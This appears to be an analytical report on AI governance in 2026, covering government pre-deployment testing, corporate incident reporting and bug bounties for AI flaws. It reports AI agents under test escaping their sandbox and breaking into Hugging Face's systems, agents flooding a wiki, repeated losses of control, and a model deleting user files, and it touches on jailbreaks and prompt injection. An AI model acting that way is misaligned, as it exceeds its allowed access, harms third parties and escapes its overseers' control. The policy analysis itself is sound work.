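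The dispute was over a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been uncooperative about fixing it. Amodei argued that the bypass was not serious enough to count as a jailbreak, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. The stated reason for the controls was therefore a disagreement about a known weakness, not a refusal to submit a model for testing. The US government lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July.

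The request to limit GPT-5.6 followed within two weeks. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch. The request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, although NIST had in May named CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact for testing. By late June companies were confused about which agency was in charge, according to KEYT, a California television station. Such unclear ownership within government makes cooperating harder even for a willing developer.

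The August framework did little to clear up the confusion, since various officials share responsibility for the review and the text remains secret. Only a handful of companies attended the briefing, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported fears that others might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House later declined to produce key documents, despite a settlement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

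This effort of learning about the process may not matter much for most of the uninformed companies, because the government does not expect to review less advanced systems. It could matter for a company approaching the frontier for the first time. Makers of open-weight models are also unsure whether they may submit their models voluntarily, so some willing companies may never apply.

### Is testing still voluntary?

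Pre-deployment testing is legally voluntary. A White House official told CNBC that companies take part by choice and need no official approval to release a model. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* contrasts those remarks with what happened to Anthropic and OpenAI. Lawyers writing for Just Security argued that the administration could not have created a mandatory approval system without a new law or existing statutory power, and that courts would quickly block an attempt.

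Critics on both the left and the right reply that the system is no longer voluntary in practice, whatever its legal status. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it "voluntary" in name only, because OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 just after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes an involuntary approval system. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns emerged afterwards.

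The critics explain the incentives better, but they have not shown that developers are punished for refusing a test. No company is known to have refused one under the framework and then faced export controls. The threat may still work, because a developer cannot rule out export controls and has billions of dollars at stake. Testing is still voluntary in the sense that no law requires it, but declining has become much riskier.

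### Lower costs or government pressure?

Easier procedures may have helped bring about the agreements of May 2026. By then CAISI had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic for nearly two years, so the next three companies probably did not have to negotiate from scratch, and they had a single official contact. They also signed before the export controls. But they signed a month after the Mythos announcement, when the White House was already becoming more interested in safety, and that interest could explain the timing equally well.

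From June onward, the two explanations lead to different predictions, and the evidence favours pressure. A review could now take up to 30 days, restrict employees' use of the model and involve several offices, under rules that most of the industry had not seen. If the burden of each review had been the main obstacle, companies should have pulled back. Instead, OpenAI restricted a launch on request, and the companies at the August briefing, including Meta, accepted the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) cites a source who said the arrangement relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". The direct benefit of testing looked less certain, and Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reported doubts about what developers would get in exchange for access.

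Acceptance does not guarantee use, and there is no public count of the models submitted since August. Pressure can also reduce testing, as the British case showed. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell whether the framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments, because its text was unpublished. A company lawyer who cannot find out has good reason to advise waiting, even if both the developer and the foreign institute want the test to go ahead.

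## Why are so few AI incidents reported by the companies involved?

Most public knowledge of AI incidents comes from journalists, and very little from the companies whose systems were involved. Easier forms have raised reporting in medicine. In aviation, legal protection seems to have raised it by making pilots who report mistakes safer from punishment. For AI companies, the lack of such protection looks like a bigger obstacle than difficult forms, because a written report of a mistake may become evidence against the company.

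### Who reports today

The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, or about 30 a month in 2025. The OECD's incident monitor peaked at 435 in a single month at the start of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, and the monitor's monthly average has recently exceeded 300.

Different methods probably explain most of that gap. Editors at the database review submissions from the public. The OECD uses software to search the web for news stories and classify them, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). AI wrote both the summary and the explanation of why the event counts as an incident for the OECD's July entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

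Both counts depend on news reports. Booth (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports, and Wei and Heim report that most of its top contributors come from civil society. Developers' share of the contributions is unknown but must be small. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* warns that the count is probably too low for this reason, and that the database's editors keep revising the totals for past years.

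News coverage also favours events that outsiders can see. About half of the incidents in the database now involve systems that generate video, voices or images, according to MIT. A near miss inside a developer's own network has no victim who might contact a reporter. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm. If AI incidents are similar, the public record omits most of the events developers could learn from. The 55 per cent rise in 2025 does not show whether companies are becoming more open, because more people were using AI and more journalists were writing about it.

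### The voluntary channels

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no frameworks for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. OpenAI told the institute that it had formal plans for responding to incidents, with thresholds for escalating them and staff on call. Such plans help a company contain an incident but do not commit it to telling anyone outside the company.

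A developer that wants to tell someone has several options.

| Voluntary channel | What it covers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near harm from an AI system, usually with a news story as evidence | The public |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Exploitable flaws, threats to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm | Other member companies |
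| Promises in safety frameworks | At Anthropic and Google DeepMind, models that reach certain levels of danger | Government |
| California's reporting portal | Critical safety incidents with models below the threshold for the legal duty | The state's emergency office |
| A company's own publications | Whatever the company chooses | The public |

The promises in companies' safety frameworks depend on what a model can do, so a serious accident with a less capable model would not trigger them. A clause in California's AI law, reproduced by CounselStack, encourages developers to report incidents with less advanced models but does not require them to.

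Some AI companies publish their own reports on malicious uses of their models. OpenAI published eight between February 2024 and October 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic and Google have published similar ones. These reports identify hostile groups, list how many accounts the company closed and describe the tactics it stopped. They surely take far longer to write than an incident form takes to fill in.

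A shortage of staff time is therefore a weak explanation for the lack of incident reports. A misuse report shows that the company caught someone else's wrongdoing. A report on the company's own failure might take less work, but it would bring the company less credit.

### What hospital staff say, and what made doctors report

Hospitals have asked staff to report errors for decades, and researchers have often studied why many don't. *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting* (Evans, Berry and colleagues, 2006) surveyed 186 doctors and 587 nurses at six hospitals in South Australia. Nearly all knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43 per cent of the doctors knew how to get a report form, compared with 88 per cent of the nurses. Half of the doctors knew what to do with a completed form.

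The most common complaint was lack of feedback, which 58 per cent of the doctors and 62 per cent of the nurses named as a barrier. Just over half of the doctors said the form took too long. Surveys like this one may understate fear, because blaming a form is less embarrassing than admitting fear of the consequences. Wei and Heim found that individuals and companies in several fields commonly gave legal uncertainty and fear of liability among their main reasons for not reporting.

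Researchers have run several trials on doctors' reporting of drug side effects, and trials are more informative than surveys. In *An Educational Intervention to Improve Physician Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Figueiras, Herdeiro and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned groups of doctors in northern Portugal to sessions that challenged common reasons for not reporting. These doctors then filed about ten times as many reports as the comparison group, although the effect faded over the following months. In a later Portuguese trial, *Workshops and telephone interventions to improve adverse drug reaction reporting* (Herdeiro, Ribeiro-Vaz and colleagues, 2012), workshops raised reporting about fourfold, while telephone calls had no significant effect.

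Neither trial shortened the form or protected doctors from lawsuits. The sessions seem to have worked by persuading doctors that reporting was worthwhile and part of their job. In the simple model of uptake, this raises *q* and perhaps *B*. Reporting rose by large multiples partly because most doctors had reported almost nothing before.

Linder, Haas and colleagues (2010) came closer to testing the effect of making reporting easier in *Secondary use of electronic health record data*. They studied 26 American clinicians, 91 per cent of whom had reported no side effects to the US drug regulator in the previous year. When a clinician recorded stopping a drug because of a side effect, software offered them a report to the regulator with much of the form already filled in. The clinicians filed 217 reports in about five months, and each took less than a minute on average.

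That is a large change to get from some software, and it fits the finding from the benefit experiments that doing a step for people works better than explaining it. But the study had no comparison group, and the software also prompted the clinicians at the right moment. It therefore made reports easier to file and made clinicians more likely to think of filing one, and the study can't separate the two effects.

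### Why pilots report to NASA

In autumn 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a hill. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, began collecting reports of such near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so NASA took over the collection the following year.

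The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has three features that matter here.

The form is short. A pilot, controller or mechanic gives a few facts about the flight and describes what happened in their own words. Nobody at the airline has to approve it.

The reports go to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and cannot punish anyone. Its analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the date-stamped strip of the form that has the reporter's name on it.

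A pilot who files a report gets limited immunity. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, the stamped strip proves that the pilot reported it. The FAA will then normally waive the fine or suspension, provided that the pilot filed within ten days, broke the rule by accident and has not had a violation in the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

The immunity reverses the usual incentive not to report, because a pilot who has just flown at the wrong altitude is better off filing. The system has received more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim, and has revealed hazards that no other source had.

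The three features arrived almost together, so we cannot tell from the ASRS how much each contributed. A 2001 Danish law offers a partial test of the effect of protecting reporters. It gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity when they reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by a working group of the Global Aviation Information Network. But the law also made reporting compulsory and allowed penalties for failing to report, so the increase reflects the threat of penalties as well as the protection.

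American railways copied the NASA design with much less success. Their Confidential Close Call Reporting System also sends reports to NASA, but according to Wei and Heim, only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Railway workers can take part only if their employer has signed up, whereas individuals in aviation can file a report without asking anyone.

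### Ease or protection?

The table arranges this evidence by what changed in each case. It also includes a survey that Wei and Heim cite, in which 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not obtain the reports.

| Setting | What changed | Result | Main influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| American clinicians | Software filled in much of the form and prompted them | 217 reports from 26 people, most of whom had filed none the year before | Ease and attention |
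| Portuguese doctors | Sessions on why reporting matters | About ten times as many reports | Attention and persuasion |
| Danish air traffic controllers | Immunity and confidentiality, with a duty to report | From about 15 reports a year to more than 900 | Protection and compulsion |
| American physicians | Nothing; a hypothetical question | 72 per cent would be more likely to report | Protection, by their own account |
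| American railways | A neutral recipient, for companies that joined | 23 of about 800 companies joined | Protection without company support |

Easy reporting clearly matters to individuals with little to fear. A doctor who reports a drug's side effect is usually blaming the drug, so a short form removes most of the obstacle. An air traffic controller who reports letting two aircraft get too close is admitting a personal error, which is uncomfortable even with a short form. These studies differ too much to compare their multiples, but they suggest that protecting reporters matters more when they might be at fault.

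The railway case matters for AI because it also shows that protecting the person who files a report achieves little if the report has to go through a company with no interest in taking part.

### No definition, too many recipients and a lawyer in between

Someone at an AI company who notices a problem must first decide whether it is an incident. According to Wei and Heim, there was still no agreed definition of the term in mid-2025. GPT-5.6's deletion of users' files counts as an incident for the OECD, but California's law would hardly ever require a company to report a data loss that injured nobody.

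Vague definitions make reporting harder and also give companies room to avoid it. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers exploited unclear rules about which documents on safety defects they had to give the US road safety regulator. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or that they were related to safety, and one later recalled its cars for the problem it had denied. A clearer definition would therefore both help willing companies and constrain reluctant ones, so if reports then increased, it would be unclear which effect was responsible.

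The company then has to decide whom to tell. An incident in which a model enters another company's computers could concern the victim, the police, a state emergency office, European regulators, CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum. The list could grow, as it has in American cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cyber incidents, some of them duplicates. A single form that went to every relevant recipient would save work, especially for small developers.

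Legal review is the most serious obstacle of the three. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wanted companies and governments to collect and share incident data alongside it. Eight years later, this had not happened as he had hoped. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he attributes the failure mostly to liability. A plaintiff has to establish a harm to win damages, and an incident report records harm in a document that the plaintiff's lawyers may be able to obtain. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about two thousand similar lawsuits were pending.

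The simple model of uptake can include this risk. A company then reports when

**B > C + pL**

where *p* is the chance that the report becomes evidence against the company and *L* is what it would add to the cost of a lawsuit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report takes $5,000 of staff and legal time, and that it has a one in 500 chance of adding $20 million to a judgment. The expected legal cost is $40,000. Halving the paperwork saves the company $2,500, while a rule that kept reports out of court would save it $40,000.

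The real values of *p* and *L* are unknown, and staying silent also carries legal risk if the incident comes out later. But the example shows why it is misleading to treat legal review as just another administrative friction. Lawyers review incident reports slowly because the reports may harm the company, so speeding up the review would shorten the wait without changing the advice.

McGregor advises companies to bring their legal and engineering departments together. Engineers would collect incidents internally, and lawyers would turn them into new engineering requirements without increasing liability. Many companies already collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, without describing them as harm.

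This could make products safer, and it would give the lawyers a constructive task instead of a veto. But the advice is about learning from incidents inside one company, so the lessons might never reach a competitor about to make the same mistake. Outsiders would also learn less from a record that lawyers had rewritten to limit liability. McGregor recommends that governments begin with security incidents, where companies are already used to sharing information, and extend collection to other harms later.

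Protections that encourage companies to report incidents may also keep evidence from people their products have hurt. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability.

### What the law now requires

Some reporting is no longer voluntary. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to help show they comply with the AI Act, and the code sets its own reporting deadlines.

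| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What triggers it | A "critical safety incident" | The same, with an identical definition | A "serious incident" |
| Follow-up | The developer may amend its report | Not comparable | Updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution |

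Developers in California file incident reports through a confidential online portal that members of the public can also use, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that state laws require little more in the initial report than the date and a brief summary. The European version requires much more work, with a timeline, an analysis of root causes and five years of record-keeping.

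There is no public count of the reports filed on California's short form, although the law as passed in 2025 requires the state to publish anonymised summaries every year from January 2027. The number may well be close to zero, because the law defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, from bodily injury up to a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and only if the event shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

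A developer must therefore judge whether its model was deceptive and whether catastrophe has become more likely before it knows whether to send a two-line notice. Those judgements take far more work than writing the notice. Arnold and Llerena propose instead that companies send a simple notice first and provide the details after they have dealt with the emergency. They would also let companies report less urgent events periodically, and in anonymous or combined form.

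Evidence from other fields suggests that companies report more when they are required to. About 90 per cent of the reports in MedWatch, the US drug regulator's central database, come from manufacturers that have to file them, according to an analysis that Wei and Heim cite. Companies also tend to report only what the law explicitly requires. Some American states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies then did not report these thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent.

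### Who learned of the July 2026 intrusion, and when

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. It is the best-documented case of how information about a serious AI incident spreads.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned of it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw models under test reaching the open internet | Internal observation |
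| June | Others at OpenAI, but the testing continued | Internal alert |
| Around 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion | Its own security monitoring |
| By 16 July | Law enforcement | Report by Hugging Face, which did not know who was responsible |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face's website |
| About ten days after the intrusion | Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | Direct contact with OpenAI |
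| 21 July | The public learned the same | OpenAI's website |

OpenAI's own technical report describes the warnings in May and June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) within days of finding the intrusion. The ten-day figure comes from Tom's Hardware, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

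For part of that time, OpenAI did not know that its own models were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which drew on a talk the company gave in August, OpenAI investigated internally and then asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It realised that its models were behind the attack only after learning that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

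Accounts of the discovery differ. OpenAI (2026) stated in July that its security team had found the unusual activity internally. In November the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. Both could be partly true if OpenAI had noticed something odd on its own network without knowing where it led. Either way, no reporting form could have helped during those days, because the company did not yet know what it had to report. With the warnings in May and June, by contrast, staff had seen the problem, but the alert did not lead anyone to stop the tests, which raises the question of who had the authority to do so.

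None of the known disclosures went through a channel built for AI incidents. Hugging Face used its website and the police. OpenAI used its website and direct contacts, and a spokesperson said, without giving dates, that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

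California's law did not clearly require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception. But they doubted that the incident met the law's other conditions. The state decided that it fell below the reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). European rules may not have covered it either, because the model that did most of the hacking had not been released.

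In a second incident, OpenAI's agents filled a disused German wiki with their own posts, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing unintended behaviour.

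The argument about standards has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* noted that a wiki full of posts fits none of the European categories cleanly. But even without a standard, OpenAI described the Hugging Face intrusion in July, after the victim had made it public, and disclosed six more incidents in September, once journalists were asking. If the employees' account is right, the company chose to withhold the wiki incident.

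The closest thing to a disclosure rate for any developer comes from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 incidents, about a third of that total at most. Many of the others may have been trivial, and the count comes from OpenAI's opponent in court. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and created a framework for disclosure.

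Lawyers at other developers have probably followed what happened to OpenAI, the company that disclosed the most. Fifteen states demanded that it preserve its evidence, and California subpoenaed the company and then sued it. California's complaint is about poor safeguards, misleading assurances and a refusal to hand over details, so OpenAI might have fared no better by saying less. A cautious lawyer could still conclude that its public admissions helped start the investigation.

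In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its AI law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Requiring every large developer to report incidents would reduce the disadvantage of disclosing them while competitors stay silent. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed that their models had escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, failed to notice them or decided not to mention them.

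## Do bug bounties go unused because they are hard to use?

People use bug bounties for ordinary software more than ever. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other organisations, received 130 per cent more reports in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to Lee's *Navigating the AI Wave* (2026). AI companies are less receptive to reports about how their models behave. Their average score on the White House commitment to encourage outside reporting was only 34.4 per cent, and many bounties pay for reports of customer data leaks but not for reports that a chatbot gives dangerous advice. Awkward forms and unclear rules probably discourage some of these reports, but the bigger obstacle seems to be that companies have chosen not to pay for them.

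Bug bounties create friction for both outsiders and the company. An outsider has to find, document and submit a flaw, and the company then has to work out which reports are true. If the company makes submitting easier, it may have more trouble telling which reports are true.

### From discovery to fix

Suppose a user notices that the chatbot in a health app sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a drug. The app's maker built the chatbot on another company's model. The table shows what happens to the flaw next.

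| Step | What can stop it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether it recurs | Terms of service may forbid automated testing, and the company may close the tester's account | Outsider |
| Finding where to report | Neither company may have a channel, or each may think the flaw belongs to the other | Outsider |
| Checking the scope | The rules may exclude harmful answers or not mention them | Outsider |
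| Getting in | The company may require an application, an invitation, proof of identity or a promise of secrecy | Outsider |
| Writing the report | The form may ask for details that only ordinary software has | Outsider |
| Sorting | A reviewer has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is | Company |
| Fixing | There may be no single fault to repair | Company |
| Warning others | Other developers' models may have the same flaw | No one in particular |

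Many researchers never disclose the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when several are affected, according to *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel's summary of a 2025 paper they wrote with 32 co-authors from AI companies, universities and bounty platforms. Researchers often don't know what to report, when or to whom. Testing could also breach terms of service that ban "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection". In *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (Stanford HAI, 2025), Longpre says that people either email the developer and nothing comes of it, or shame the company on social media.

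The paper proposes that outsiders fill in a standard flaw report, which would name the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and identify the policy the flaw violates. Software would complete some fields, and others would be optional. For flaws in a model's answers, the reporter would also state how often the bad answer appears.

Developers would open programmes that cover safety as well as security and offer a safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue or ban people who follow the testing rules. Outsiders could report anonymously. A shared Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, including other developers and app makers, and decide how long dangerous flaws should stay secret.

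In the health app case, the user would no longer have to find out whose model the chatbot runs on. That saves more work than a better form does, because one report replaces several. A safe harbour removes a risk rather than a chore, like the immunity that pilots get for reporting their mistakes. Longpre and Appel don't estimate how many reports legal fear prevents, so we can only guess how much a safe harbour would increase reporting. In April 2025 the team planned to build a prototype website and was discussing a trial of the centre with partners.

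### Which flaws companies accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products, from makers of large models to small app developers. They took the companies from product lists by the market research firm Gartner and searched for each one's policy on its website, on bounty platforms and through search engines.

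Forty per cent of the companies ran a bounty, and another 16 per cent accepted reports without paying for them. Twenty-one companies gave only a contact address. The remaining 36 per cent had no channel that the researchers could find, so an outsider would probably not have found one either. Only 8 per cent of model makers lacked a channel.

Only 48 companies (18 per cent) mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues tallied the flaws that these companies' policies included and excluded, and some of the results are below.

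| Type of flaw | Policies that include it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection (text from an attacker that changes what an AI system does) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucinations (false answers) | 1 | 6 |

A jailbreak is no harder to report than a copied model, so the length of the form cannot explain this pattern. One possible reason is self-interest, since a company loses valuable property if someone copies its model, whereas a false answer mostly hurts the user. Another possible reason is that some flaws cannot be fixed. OpenAI argued that problems with a model's behaviour suit bounties badly because they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google wrote that preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible, and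 that a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who tries it.

A company that pays for reports of a flaw it cannot remove may pay for the same discovery repeatedly. That is a serious concern, but it doesn't justify having nowhere to send such reports, because a company can learn from them which failures are common or getting worse. Piao and colleagues recommend at least tracking them. They found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of publicly reported AI incidents, while about 5 per cent of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

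Friction could matter more among the 115 companies whose policies didn't mention AI. Some of them accept reports of AI flaws anyway. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy never mentioned flaws of that kind. An outsider reading the policy could not have known that Cursor would act on such a report, and might reasonably have given up. Adding a sentence on scope would take such a company almost no effort.

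Many of the policies also offered no legal protection. Two-thirds of those that mentioned AI contained a safe harbour, compared with 18 per cent of the others. Sixty-five per cent of the AI policies gave a deadline for the company to respond, compared with 31 per cent of the rest. These figures describe written policies, and a company may be slower or more generous in practice.

### What four large developers offer

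OpenAI has changed its policy since Piao and colleagues studied it. In 2025 it directed people with complaints about its models to a separate channel that paid nothing. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for flaws that could cause harm but aren't security weaknesses (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers AI agents that an attacker can hijack, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to harm and OpenAI could take specific steps to fix them, so eligibility still depends largely on whether the company can fix the flaw.

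This programme does not cover jailbreaks. OpenAI runs occasional private campaigns for them, which researchers must apply to join. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), applicants had three weeks to sign up, and the company offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get past the model's safeguards on ten questions about biology and chemistry. Some of this friction is there for a good reason, since a company should check who will be probing a model for dangerous biological knowledge. But someone who finds such a flaw between campaigns may have no paid way to report it.

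OpenAI's older security bounty gets steady use. It paid rewards for 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine, or about 12 a month. In November the company raised its top payout to $172,000, as Pogorelec reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

Anthropic's policy in 2025 invited reports on any safety concern with its Claude models, and the company had extended its bounty to jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues attribute this approach to a belief that safeguards will improve with attention. Because Anthropic pays for a kind of flaw that Google excludes, Google's exclusion looks more like a choice than a technical necessity.

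Google sends reports of abuse risks to a separate programme with its own rewards. It also runs one of the largest security bounties, and in 2023 it paid 632 researchers from 68 countries across all its programmes (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, 2025). Microsoft publishes a table showing how it rates the severity of different AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that Microsoft had changed its AI rules more often than any other company they studied, mostly to adjust rewards. Frequent revision keeps the rules relevant, but researchers have to reread them each time.

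A single condition in a bounty's rules can create a lot of work. Under OpenAI's rules, a report that an attacker can hijack an agent qualifies only if the attack succeeds at least half the time. Models respond differently to the same input, so the reporter has to repeat the test. If the true success rate is 60 per cent, a reporter who makes ten attempts has about a one in six chance of seeing fewer than five successes and wrongly concluding that the flaw doesn't qualify. If the true rate is 40 per cent, the flaw will appear to qualify in more than a third of ten-attempt tests. A hundred attempts would reduce both errors to 3 per cent or less, but running them by hand is tedious, and automating them could breach another company's terms of service.

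The condition keeps OpenAI's reviewers from spending time on flukes, but it also excludes real dangers. An attack that works one time in ten could still hurt many people if an attacker tried it on thousands of users.

### Higher rewards or less trouble?

A researcher who cares only about money will report a flaw when

**s × R > C + ℓ**

where *R* is the reward, *s* is the chance that the company accepts the report, *C* is the cost of finding and documenting the flaw, and *ℓ* is the expected cost of a lawsuit or a closed account. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reward is $5,000, the work is worth $500 and there is no legal risk. A researcher who puts the chance of acceptance at 8 per cent expects to earn $400 and doesn't bother. Raising the reward to $7,000 would change the decision, but so would clearer rules that let the researcher see that the flaw has a 12 per cent chance.

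The best evidence on rewards comes from Google. In July 2024 it raised the maximum payment for flaws in its most sensitive systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the payment for the least sensitive ones unchanged. Wang, Banchio and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, compared the flaws that researchers reported in the 18 months before the change with those reported in the six months after.

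The total rose by about 37 per cent, though statistical tests could not clearly attribute this to the rewards. Reports of flaws that reviewers rated high or critical rose from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average payment for them more than tripled. That is an *elasticity* of 0.24, meaning that a 10 per cent rise in pay went with a 2.4 per cent rise in reports. Reports of exceptional quality had a much higher elasticity, 1.34, but they were so rare that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 5.39. Reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems also had an elasticity above 1.

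After Google raised its rewards, about as many people submitted a first report each month as before, but a few of these newcomers were unusually productive, and experienced researchers turned to more valuable targets. Some of the productive newcomers may have come from other companies' bounty programs. If so, the industry would gain less from all companies raising rewards than Google gained from raising its own.

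Wang, Banchio and colleagues explain the result by dividing researchers into professionals, who look for flaws to earn a living, and incidental finders, who come across them while using a product. An incidental finder needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but raising the reward further changes little. The person who notices a dangerous dose in a health app is an incidental finder. A clear address and a short form should matter more to such people than a six-figure prize, while OpenAI's new top payout is more likely to attract professionals.

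It is harder to tell whether money or fear of legal action matters more. Piao and colleagues cite earlier research in which bug hunters complained about slow replies, disputes over severity and limited feedback. Wang, Banchio and colleagues cite a survey in which bug hunters named rewards among their most important motives. People who stay away because they fear a lawsuit are unlikely to be bug hunters, so research on bug hunters probably understates that fear. AI researchers may have more reason than most to fear a lawsuit, since a third of the policies that mention AI flaws offer no safe harbour.

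### When writing a report became almost free

Until recently, the effort of writing a convincing report discouraged people with nothing to report. AI has removed most of that effort. In the example above, a researcher who had to do $500 of work for a $5,000 reward needed at least a 10 per cent chance of success. If AI brings the cost down to $5, a 0.1 per cent chance is enough to break even, but the work of reviewing the report does not fall by as much.

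The consequences are clearest at curl, a free, widely used program for transferring data. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a security team of seven that received three or four reports a week. Assessing each report took from hours to several days and usually involved several people. During 2025, more and more of the reports described flaws that AI had made up. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports, explaining that a bounty gave people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" (quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*).

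| Date | What curl's maintainers did | What arrived |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Paid for valid reports | 3 to 4 reports a week |
| End of January 2026 | Ended the bounty and left HackerOne for GitHub | |
| 1 March | Returned to HackerOne, without rewards | |
| April | | About twice as many reports as in 2025; 15 to 16 per cent confirmed |
| July | Accepted no reports | |
| Late October | Moved minor flaws to a public list | About 10 reports a day for several days |
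| 5 November | | 45 claimed flaws at once from Anthropic's scanner; 5 confirmed |

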